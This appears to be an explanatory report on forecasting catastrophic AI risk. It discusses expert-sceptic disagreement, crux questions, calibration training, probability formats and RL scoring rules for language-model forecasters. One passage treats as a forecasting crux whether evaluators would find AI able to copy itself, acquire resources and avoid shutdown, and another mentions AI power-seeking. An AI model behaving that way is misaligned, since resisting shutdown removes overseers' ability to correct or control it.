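In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find better questions about AI. It brought together 11 people who thought AI was very dangerous and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism, a movement that prioritises extinction risks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

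At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, and many participants who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The institute doesn't think misunderstanding explains the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

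The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The institute assessed them by Value of Information, which is how much one person expects to learn from the answer, and Value of Discrimination, which is how much the answer is likely to reduce a disagreement.

A scoring rule provides a simple way to calculate how much someone expects to learn. Let c be the chance that the near-term question resolves yes, and let a and b be the person's estimates of the catastrophe after a yes and after a no. To be consistent, their present estimate, q, must equal ca + (1 − c)b. Learning the answer then improves their expected Brier score on the catastrophe question by

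c(1 − c)(a − b)².

An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it by q(1 − q), so dividing the first number by the second gives the share of the oracle's value that the question provides.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to 0.091 per cent if the answer were no. For a sceptic with these estimates, the question is worth 0.08 per cent as much as the oracle under the Brier score and 1.8 per cent as much under the log score, which is more sensitive at low probabilities. The institute reports that at least half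 the participants in each group had at least one question worth at least 5 to 10 per cent as much as an oracle.

A question can be informative without bringing people's estimates closer together. Suppose Priya puts the risk at 20 per cent and Tom puts it at 0.1 per cent. Priya gives the question a 50 per cent chance of resolving yes, and would move to 25 per cent after a yes and 15 per cent after a no. Tom gives a yes a 1 per cent chance, and would move to 1 per cent after a yes and 0.09 per cent after a no. A yes would widen the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to 24, and a no would narrow it to 14.9.

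Priya expects the gap to average 19.5 points after the answer, and Tom expects it to average 15.0. Each expects the average change in the gap to come entirely from the other's estimate. This happens with any question if both people are consistent and the answer can't reverse which of them is more worried. If Priya expected the answer to lower her own estimate on average, she should have lowered it already.

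In the real project, answering one of the best questions would be expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5 per cent. Questions about AI's economic effects and many of its general abilities were poor cruxes. The concerned group would learn most from questions about whether researchers can make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that persuades one group might therefore not persuade the other.

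Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. A question that resolves in 2030 provides little evidence about who is right if one side expects the important changes four centuries later.

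The institute chose sceptics who had already given very low estimates in the XPT, many of them after months of hearing the same case for AI risk, so they were unusually unlikely to change their minds. One reader of the results argued that a complicated case for AI risk must be weak if it couldn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. That argument would be stronger if the institute had chosen sceptics at random from among good forecasters.

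### Clusters and conditional trees

Since no single question closes much of the gap, one option is to use a cluster of indicators, which is a set of near-term questions whose answers, taken together, should favour one view over another. If five independent answers each favoured the same view by 2 to 1, the combined evidence would favour it by 32 to 1. If the answers all depended on the same development, the combined evidence could be little more than 2 to 1. The institute did not ask how the cruxes in its AI project were correlated, so it doesn't know how participants would respond to several of the answers at once.

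A conditional tree deals with this by making each question depend on earlier answers. The designer starts with the final event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and looks for the most informative question about the next few years, then for the best follow-up to a yes and to a no. Forecasters give a probability for each branch and for the catastrophe at the end of each path. The institute has worked with AI experts on such a tree.

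Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, she sees a 30 per cent chance that governments will agree on strict limits by 2035. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 4 per cent with the limits and 14 per cent without them. If the ability does not appear, she puts it at 1 per cent. Her overall estimate should be

0.2 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 14) + 0.8 × 1 = 3 per cent.

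If the ability appears, her estimate should rise to 11 per cent, and if the governments then fail to agree, to 14 per cent. She commits to these changes in advance by writing the tree, so she can't easily explain away bad news later. The tree also breaks a small probability into larger ones, some of which an organiser can score within a few years.

Forecasters who use the tree must still estimate the chance of catastrophe at the end of each path, which is the hardest judgement. An organiser can also score a later question only if the earlier events on its path happen. In this example there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody will score the question about governments. Errors can also compound along a long path. Someone who overstates the chance of each of five steps by half will overstate the chance of the whole path almost eightfold.

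### Who took part, and what they had to gain

Nobody knows what wider population the XPT experts represent. The institute contacted people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked them to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and analysts decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result "a convenience sample". About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and this difference may have raised the experts' estimates.

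Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than most.

The materials may also have influenced participants. The background reading for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent. Survey wording can have an enormous effect on the public's answers to such questions, but by 2024 the institute had not tested whether it affected its superforecasters or experts.

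Some participants thought the incentives were too weak for the work involved. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for teammates to reply. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent and others resembled an argument between two ten-year-olds. In hindsight, he would have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure. The prizes for explanations depended on teammates' votes, so they rewarded arguments that teammates found useful, whether or not they led to accurate forecasts.

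### Panels since 2025

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked different people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several of them, including one in which the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. The median can change when the respondents change, even if nobody has changed their mind. Keeping the same panel members avoids that problem, although the first members may still be unrepresentative.

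In the first results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems.

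Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one measure. In the XPT, their median year for advanced AI was 2060, compared with the experts' 2046. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The two questions measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how far the superforecasters have moved, but it does show that a group that was cautious about AI risk in 2022 need not be cautious about AI progress now.

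The institute also had to correct an early LEAP report after criticism of how it had presented one question, as comments under *Introducing LEAP* describe. The question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge which scenario had come true, not how likely each scenario was. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and reporting that 20 per cent as the chance of rapid progress would be a serious mistake. The mistake would be worse for a rare catastrophe, because the share of the panel giving eccentric answers could greatly exceed the true probability.

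Other recent surveys also have limits. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but people who think such risks are negligible are unlikely to attend such a summit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of 24 kinds of harm over three rounds. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's views and then answer again. The ratings can help a government decide which dangers to examine first, but agreement after three rounds isn't evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

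In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked LEAP's members about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, both from any cause and directly from AI. For many of the questions about major risks, it also asked them to assume particular scenarios for AI progress. These conditional forecasts can reveal disagreements between people who give the same overall forecast. One person might give rapid progress a 30 per cent chance and put the risk of catastrophe in that scenario at 10 per cent, while another might give rapid progress a 90 per cent chance and put the risk at 3.3 per cent. If neither sees any danger from slower progress, both will report an overall risk of about 3 per cent. If progress then turns out to be rapid, the first person's estimate of the risk should be about three times the second's.

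## Can people be trained to judge small probabilities?

Practice improves most skills because people can see their mistakes, but a forecaster who understates small risks may never see hers. Suppose Leah answers 100 questions about independent events, each with a true probability of 0.5 per cent, and says 0.1 per cent every time. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the events happens. If none does, any lower answer would have scored better, so her results would encourage her to lower estimates that are already too low.

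If one event happens, her record suggests a risk of 1 per cent, twice the true figure. Someone whose forecasts of 0.1 per cent were ten times too high would probably see no events either, so a learner can't tell from a record with no events whether to raise or lower their forecasts.

### What an hour of training achieved

Training improves forecasts on ordinary questions. The Good Judgment Project tested this in each of the four IARPA tournaments by randomly assigning volunteers to a control group or to a course that took less than an hour. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, update on new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

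Each year the volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open, then adjusted for the question's difficulty. Trained forecasters scored 10 per cent better than the control group in the first year, 12 per cent in the second, and 6 and 7 per cent in the last two. These are good results for an hour of training, although the comparison left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer.

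Experience alone improved accuracy much less. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers with the same training. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they chose how often to update, so they may have been more accurate because they were more diligent.

The organisers deliberately avoided questions about rare events. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), they wanted questions that experts thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of resolving yes. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) examines 123 events from the second year, of which 23 happened. Its analysis replaced forecasts of 0 with 0.1 per cent, so it couldn't distinguish a careful forecast of 1 in 1,000 from a claim of impossibility.

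The Brier score would have hidden most of any improvement in judging small probabilities anyway. If every question had concerned a 1 per cent risk, a course that moved people's forecasts from 0.1 per cent to exactly 1 per cent would have improved their average score by only 0.8 per cent.

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because tournaments can't measure the risk of extreme events. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that nobody had tested whether the project's selection and training could produce teams able to handle tail risks. They also conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

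The paper's own illustration suggests why ordinary skill might not be enough. In its hypothetical curves, based on earlier tournament data, superforecasters can catch half of all real events while raising false alarms in 16 per cent of the other cases. Regular forecasters raise false alarms in 31 per cent of those cases to catch the same share. If the same skill carried over to a disaster that strikes once in 1,000 cases, superforecasters judging 10,000 cases would catch five of the ten disasters and raise about 1,600 false alarms. The chance of a disaster after one of their alarms would be 0.31 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent after an alarm from regular forecasters. That is a real improvement, but officials would have to be willing to act on alarms that are wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

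Taleb and his co-authors prefer precaution to forecasting when a whole system could collapse. Tetlock and colleagues answer that precaution is expensive, so a government still has to decide which threats are too implausible to act on, and that decision depends on a probability even if nobody states it. This is a good argument for trying to improve such judgements, but it isn't evidence that training can do so.

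### Calibration games

Learners can get much faster feedback from questions that already have answers. In a calibration game, a player answers a factual question, states a confidence and immediately sees a score. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the design of one such game, Calibrate Your Judgment, which has thousands of questions on subjects from trivia to politics. The paper also plots how often players were right at each level of confidence.

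Greenberg argues that a good score for learners needs more than properness. User testing suggested that people expect to gain points when they are right, lose points when they are wrong and get zero for saying 50 per cent. But a standard version of the quadratic score, closely related to the Brier score, awards points to someone who gave the correct answer only a 30 per cent chance. Greenberg also wants the score to have upper and lower limits, so that one terrible answer can't ruin a player's total, and is willing to give up properness where it conflicts with helping people learn.

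Rounding scores and limiting how low they can go are sensible choices for most players, but they are poorly suited to rare events, where nearly all the information comes from a few surprises. Suppose a game awards 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points, where p is the probability the player gave to the correct answer, so that 50 per cent earns 0 and certainty earns 100. If the game rounds scores to whole numbers, a player who gave an event a 1 per cent chance earns 99 points when it doesn't happen, and a player who gave it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 earns 100. The last two scores would differ only if the event happened, and a lower limit on the score could hide the difference even then.

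Experiments on calibration training have found large gains, often after a single round of feedback. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran one of the few that tested extreme probabilities. They asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answer, which implied a 2 per cent chance of the answer falling outside. It fell outside 41 per cent of the time before feedback and 23 per cent afterwards.

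### How people misjudge small risks

According to Karger and colleagues, people tend to give too much weight to a tiny risk once a question draws their attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. An organiser can therefore change a forecast just by asking for it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied this pattern mainly in choices between gambles with stated odds, so some of it may reflect how people use probabilities rather than how they estimate them.

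Even committed forecasters sometimes give a small risk a probability of zero. In the XPT, 7 of 163 forecasters gave exactly 0 for human extinction from AI by 2100, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war (Grilo 2024, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*). Nine of 159 gave 0 for natural causes other than disease, a category that includes asteroids. Zero can't be right for that category, since an asteroid helped to wipe out the dinosaurs, but some of the nine may only have meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

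Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that some supporters of precaution think governments should treat a forecast risk of 0.000001 per cent as if it were 0.001 per cent if forecasters can't tell the two apart. One reader replied that forecasters probably mostly overestimate such risks, because people who rarely think about one-in-100-million events will say 0.001 per cent for anything that seems extremely unlikely. If so, the forecasts already err on the side of caution, but nobody has enough data on such small risks to be sure.

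People also tend to give an event a lower probability than the total they give its separate causes. A forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 3 per cent, then give 1 per cent to nuclear war, 1.5 per cent to pandemics, 2 per cent to AI and 1 per cent to everything else. Those add up to 5.5 per cent, and the small chance of two catastrophes in one century can't explain the gap. People think of more ways a catastrophe could happen when each cause is named than when they are asked about "any cause".

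Listing the paths to an outcome can instead make people judge it less likely if someone else supplies the probability of each path. Psychologists have found this in experiments and call it the Unlikelihood Effect. Ten separate paths with a 1 per cent chance each make an outcome about 10 per cent likely, but a reader who sees ten small numbers may think it is very unlikely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. An organiser who shows forecasters a breakdown should therefore check whether they all understand that the probabilities add up.

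### Checking forecasts against each other

Mistakes like these are useful for training because an organiser can point them out without waiting for a disaster. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish coherence, whether judgements obey the laws of probability, from correspondence, whether they match the facts. Learners get almost no feedback on correspondence when events are rare, but they can get unlimited feedback on coherence.

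Asking about the same risk over different time spans is a good test of whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. The simplest mistake is to give war a 1 per cent chance of starting in each of the next three years but only a 2 per cent chance of starting during the whole period. Other sets of forecasts are logically possible but hard to believe. Suppose Leah forecasts the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and gives it a 1 per cent chance in 2027, 3 per cent by the end of 2036 and 5 per cent by the end of 2100. If no weapon is used in 2027, her forecasts imply a 2.02 per cent chance over the nine years from 2028 to 2036. This is the difference between her first two numbers divided by the chance that 2027 passes without use, or 0.02/0.99. The same calculation for 2037 to 2100 gives 0.02/0.97, or 2.06 per cent over 64 years.

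| Period | Leah's risk for the period, if nothing has happened before it | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2028 to 2036 | 2.02 per cent | 0.23 per cent |
| 2037 to 2100 | 2.06 per cent | 0.033 per cent |

Her answers are consistent only if she expects the yearly risk to fall about thirtyfold. She may have a reason, such as a crisis that should be over by 2028. If she thinks the risk is constant, she has to choose between her answers. A constant 1 per cent a year would mean a 52 per cent chance by 2100, while a 5 per cent chance by 2100 would mean only 0.07 per cent a year. The check shows that these yearly risks differ fourteenfold, but not which answer is wrong.

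Coherent probabilities can also be consistently wrong. If Leah divided all her probabilities by ten, the parts would still add up to the whole.

### Percentages or "1 in X"?

How an organiser asks for a small probability can matter more than what a forecaster knows about the risk. The clearest example is a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answers were 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. Both medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

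In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss at 1 in 2, a lifetime risk of dying from lightning at 1 in 300,000 and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president at 1 in 10 million. It then asked them to estimate the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median answers fell by a factor of more than half a million, to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. With a world population of 8 billion, the earlier median for AI implies 160 million expected deaths, and the follow-up median implies about 270.

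The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change moved the answers. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the institute removed the lowest-probability ones from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, as Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in their 2024 interview. They may have been copying, or they may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Percentages can instead make estimates too high, because many people use "1 or 2 per cent" to mean "hardly any chance". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 per cent.

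Research on how people read risks doesn't settle which format to use. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies, such as 5 in 10,000, may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1 per cent. But it warns against asking people to compare "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers will think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Pighin et al. (2023) summarise evidence that the same risk seems larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage or as a count out of a round number such as 1,000. Someone who finds "1 in 1,000" alarming may therefore write a bigger X to express the same vague feeling. That would help explain the direction of the change in the survey, but hardly its size.

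Paying people for accuracy may not remove these effects. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows that reported beliefs depend on an uninformative default set by the design of the question, even when the incentives reward honesty. This happened in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report the probability they have in mind, but many may not have a definite one until the question suggests it.

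The institute had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts when Rodriguez interviewed Karger. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, so their estimates would probably change less than the public's. But even a change a thousand times smaller would be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians on AI.

Researchers can compare formats fairly by asking about small probabilities whose true values they already know. Karger tried this on Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. One person's success proves little, and the example helped because lightning and stings are similar dangers and both figures covered a lifetime. Spread over 80 years, a lifetime risk of 1 in 300,000 is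 1 in 24 million a year, so a forecaster who compared the lifetime figure with the chance of a pandemic next year would be badly misled.

Pavel Atanasov was then leading a large experiment for the institute on questions of this kind. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate small probabilities than others. He cautioned that only a few hundred people had taken part and that the result might not hold. Atanasov's 2025 finding, described earlier, was that rewards for accuracy help on low-probability questions, but it doesn't show which question format an organiser should use.

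### Practising in simulated worlds

Karger and colleagues propose that forecasters should practise in simulated worlds before they forecast real existential risks. The designer writes a computer model of, say, an epidemic and runs it a million times. If a disaster occurs in 1,000 runs, its probability in the model is 0.1 per cent, with a sampling error of about 3 per cent of that figure. The forecaster sees some of the information a real analyst would have and estimates the probability of the disaster. The designer immediately scores the estimate against the known frequency, not against the outcome of a single run.

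This removes the problem Leah had. Someone who says 0.1 per cent when the simulated risk is 1 per cent gets the full expected log loss of 0.014 on the first question, and can see that the answer was too low. Detecting the same error reliably in a real tournament would take more than a thousand questions.

Learners can also use simulations to see how suddenly a small probability can change. Suppose a dangerous germ has a 1 per cent chance of escaping from a laboratory each year, and each infected person infects R others on average. In one standard model, a chain of infections that starts with one person continues indefinitely with probability 1 − 1/R if R is above 1, and always dies out otherwise. The yearly risk of a lasting epidemic is therefore 0 if R is 0.9, 0.09 per cent if it is 1.1 and 0.33 per cent if it is 1.5. After seeing this in a few simulations, a learner may stop assuming that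 a slightly more infectious germ is only slightly more dangerous. Karger and colleagues want people to practise on stable systems as well, so that they don't learn to expect runaway growth everywhere.

It is doubtful whether the skill would carry over to real disasters. Karger and colleagues admit that researchers have found for a century that training is hard to transfer, even between subjects that differ only superficially. A simulation also contains its designer's assumptions. If the designer believes that deterrence is stable, learners will score well by giving low probabilities of nuclear war, and they may keep doing so when they forecast real events. The paper therefore suggests building the views of competing schools into the simulations. Karger has also suggested moving away from known frequencies in stages, for example by asking first about lightning deaths this year, then about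 lightning deaths in 50 years, when technology may have changed the risk.

### Breaking a disaster into steps

Another proposal is to avoid judging tiny probabilities where possible. People find it easier to judge a 25 per cent chance than a 0.1 per cent chance, so Karger and colleagues also recommend the conditional trees described in the last section as an aid to estimating. If a disaster requires five steps and each has a 25 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent.

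When forecasters multiply the chances of each step in a disaster, they may forget that each chance should assume the earlier steps have happened. Early steps often make later ones more likely, because they share a cause or because they show that the safeguards are weaker than anyone thought. If five steps are each given a 25 per cent chance, the result is about 0.1 per cent. If the chance of each later step rises to 50 per cent once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 1.6 per cent, which is 16 times as high. Forecasters are also reluctant to say that a step is almost certain. If ten steps each have a 99 per cent chance and a forecaster says 90 per cent for all of them, the result is 35 per cent when it should be 90.

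A tree can also leave out whole routes to the same disaster. If it includes only the 0.1 per cent route and another route has a 1 per cent chance, the total will be about 11 times too low even if the estimates for all five steps are perfect. Adding a branch for "some other way" helps, but the forecaster has to estimate its probability with no steps to work from.

The lower estimate that comes from breaking a question into steps is sometimes the better one. Grilo, commenting on Morris, pointed out that for the XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors to be met, 99.99994 per cent of humanity would have to die. Forecasters may have been imagining a loss of 99 or 99.99 per cent, which would leave 80 million or 800,000 people alive. Asking about each level separately would show whether they had thought about the last few survivors. A forecaster can guard against both kinds of error by estimating the probability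 of the disaster both directly and in steps, and looking for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

### Giving more weight to better-calibrated experts

An organiser who can't train experts may still be able to find out which ones to trust. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. A joint European and US programme on the consequences of nuclear reactor accidents used it to test its experts in the 1990s, and scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat have used it to assess the danger from the island's volcano.

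Each expert first answers a set of test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each quantity the expert gives three values, which the true answer should have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. If the shares that actually fall in them are s₁ to s₄, and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the organiser calculates

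2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where n is the number of test questions. A standard statistical table turns this into the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through luck.

Suppose two volcanologists each answer ten test questions. Elena's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives her a calibration score of 0.83. Marco's ranges are too narrow, so his intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, and his score is 0.0018. The organiser then multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a large weight just by giving enormous ranges. Marco's narrower ranges increase his weight, but not nearly enough to make up for a calibration score 460 times lower than Elena's. The organiser may also exclude anyone below a minimum score. The final estimate is a weighted average of the remaining experts'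 distributions for the questions that matter.

The real quantities usually stay unknown, so researchers have mostly tested the method by calculating weights from some of the test questions and checking the combined forecast on the others. The weighted forecasts tend to be much more informative than a simple average of all the experts' forecasts, but they tend to lose some calibration on questions not used to set the weights. This loss supports the critics' complaint that ten or so questions are too few to separate skill from luck. Another objection is that an expert who knows last year's gas emissions may not be any better at judging an unprecedented eruption.

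The test hardly covers the tails. If values to which an expert gives a 1 in 1,000 chance actually turn up one time in 100, there is still a 90 per cent chance that none will turn up in ten test questions. Elena has earned her weight by being right about 5 and 95 per cent, and the organiser has to hope that she is equally good at 0.1 per cent. Test questions about small probabilities with known values, like the one about bee stings, would check this more directly, because the organiser could compare each answer with the true frequency instead of waiting for something rare to happen.

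## How does reward design change what AI forecasters say about rare events?

A person learning to forecast disasters may wait decades for feedback, but a language model can practise on thousands of questions whose answers are already known, as long as it hasn't seen those answers. Developers therefore choose events that happened after the model's training data ended, and show it only news published before the forecast date. They train it with reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt a numerical reward and makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Developers usually calculate the reward with a proper scoring rule.

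A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several forecasts for the same question, each with its own reasoning. The developer scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes the above-average forecasts and their reasoning more likely, and the below-average ones less likely.

Suppose a model writes four forecasts and the reward is minus the Brier score. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is from the group's average.

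| Forecast | If the event does not happen | If the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | +0.025 | −0.170 |
| 5 per cent | +0.023 | −0.112 |
| 10 per cent | +0.016 | −0.019 |
| 30 per cent | −0.064 | +0.301 |

A single outcome can reinforce a bad forecast. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2 per cent is reinforced more than one of 10 per cent, even if the true probability was 10 per cent. But over many questions with a true probability of 10 per cent, the forecast of 10 per cent gains the most on average, so subtracting the group's average reward preserves the incentive to forecast honestly.

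This kind of training works on ordinary questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), it improved a small model's score on a variant of the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, which beat OpenAI's much larger o1 model. Polymarket prices did better still, at 0.151. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions with the Brier score as its reward. An answer that isn't a valid probability gets −1, the same as the worst possible forecast. Avoiding one formatting mistake can therefore raise the total reward as much as correcting 12,000 forecasts that put a 1 per cent risk at 0.1 per cent.

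### Five rewards for the same model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including Tetlock, tested how much the choice of proper scoring rule matters. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times from the same starting point, changing only the reward. Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two were Beta(2,8), which puts most of its weight on fairly low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50 per cent.

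The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One example is whether the Trump administration would suspend its 50 per cent tariffs on India by a certain date. The team used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for the test. The model wrote eight forecasts per question in training and five in the test. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

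| Reward used in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| None (untrained model) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

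All five rewards improved the model, most of them by nearly the same amount. The Brier-trained and log-trained models both improved on the untrained model's Brier score by about 0.02, and the Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one by only 0.0005.

Training a model on a scoring rule didn't reliably make it the best model under that rule. The Beta(2,8)-trained model came third under the Beta(2,8) score, behind the models trained on the log and Brier scores, and the Beta(8,8)-trained model came last of the five under the Beta(8,8) score. The ranking also depended on the test method, as the Beta(2,8)-trained model came first under the Beta(2,8) score when the team scored only one answer per question.

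The Beta(8,8) result is the most relevant to small probabilities. That rule puts less than one ten-thousandth of its weight on probabilities below 10 per cent, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 per cent from one of 8 per cent. Under the Beta(2,8) score, which emphasises lower probabilities, the model trained with Beta(8,8) scored −0.1093, worse than the untrained model's −0.1067. The trained model did worse under all three of the team's test methods. This comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a proper reward can make forecasts worse in the range to which it gives little weight.

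### Bias, information and noise

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement in the Brier score into three parts: bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that helps predict outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means that part made the score worse.

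| Reward used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

The Brier-trained model gained more from information, and the log-trained model gained more from giving steadier answers. A developer who can average many forecasts can tolerate some noise, because it partly cancels out. Steadiness matters more if a government will act on a single answer.

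To check whether these differences were luck, the team trained three more models with each reward. This time the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 versus 0.1662), and the two groups ranked events equally well. The Brier-trained model's tiny lead in the main comparison is therefore not evidence that either reward is better. The difference in information and noise persisted, so it is the study's most credible finding about reward choice, although three runs per reward is a small sample.

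These results may not carry over to catastrophes. About 28 per cent of the events happened, so most of the evidence concerns events that were not rare. The calibration error groups forecasts into ten bins, so the 0 to 10 per cent bin can't show whether the model distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20. The team also limited every forecast to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent.

Suppose 100 of the 965 test questions had concerned risks of 1 per cent, and a model had answered 0.1 per cent to each. This would have worsened its average Brier score by about 0.000008 and its average log score by about 0.0015. Both are much smaller than the differences between the log-trained and Brier-trained models, so nobody would have noticed the mistake from the average scores.

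### Which low probabilities does Beta(2,8) favour?

Turtel and colleagues describe Beta(2,8) as placing greater weight on errors at lower probabilities, which makes it sound like a good reward for rare events. Its weight function shows which probabilities benefit. A Beta(a,b) rule gives a threshold t a weight proportional to t^(a − 1) × (1 − t)^(b − 1), scaled so that the total weight is 1. For Beta(2,8), that is

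w(t) = 72t(1 − t)⁷.

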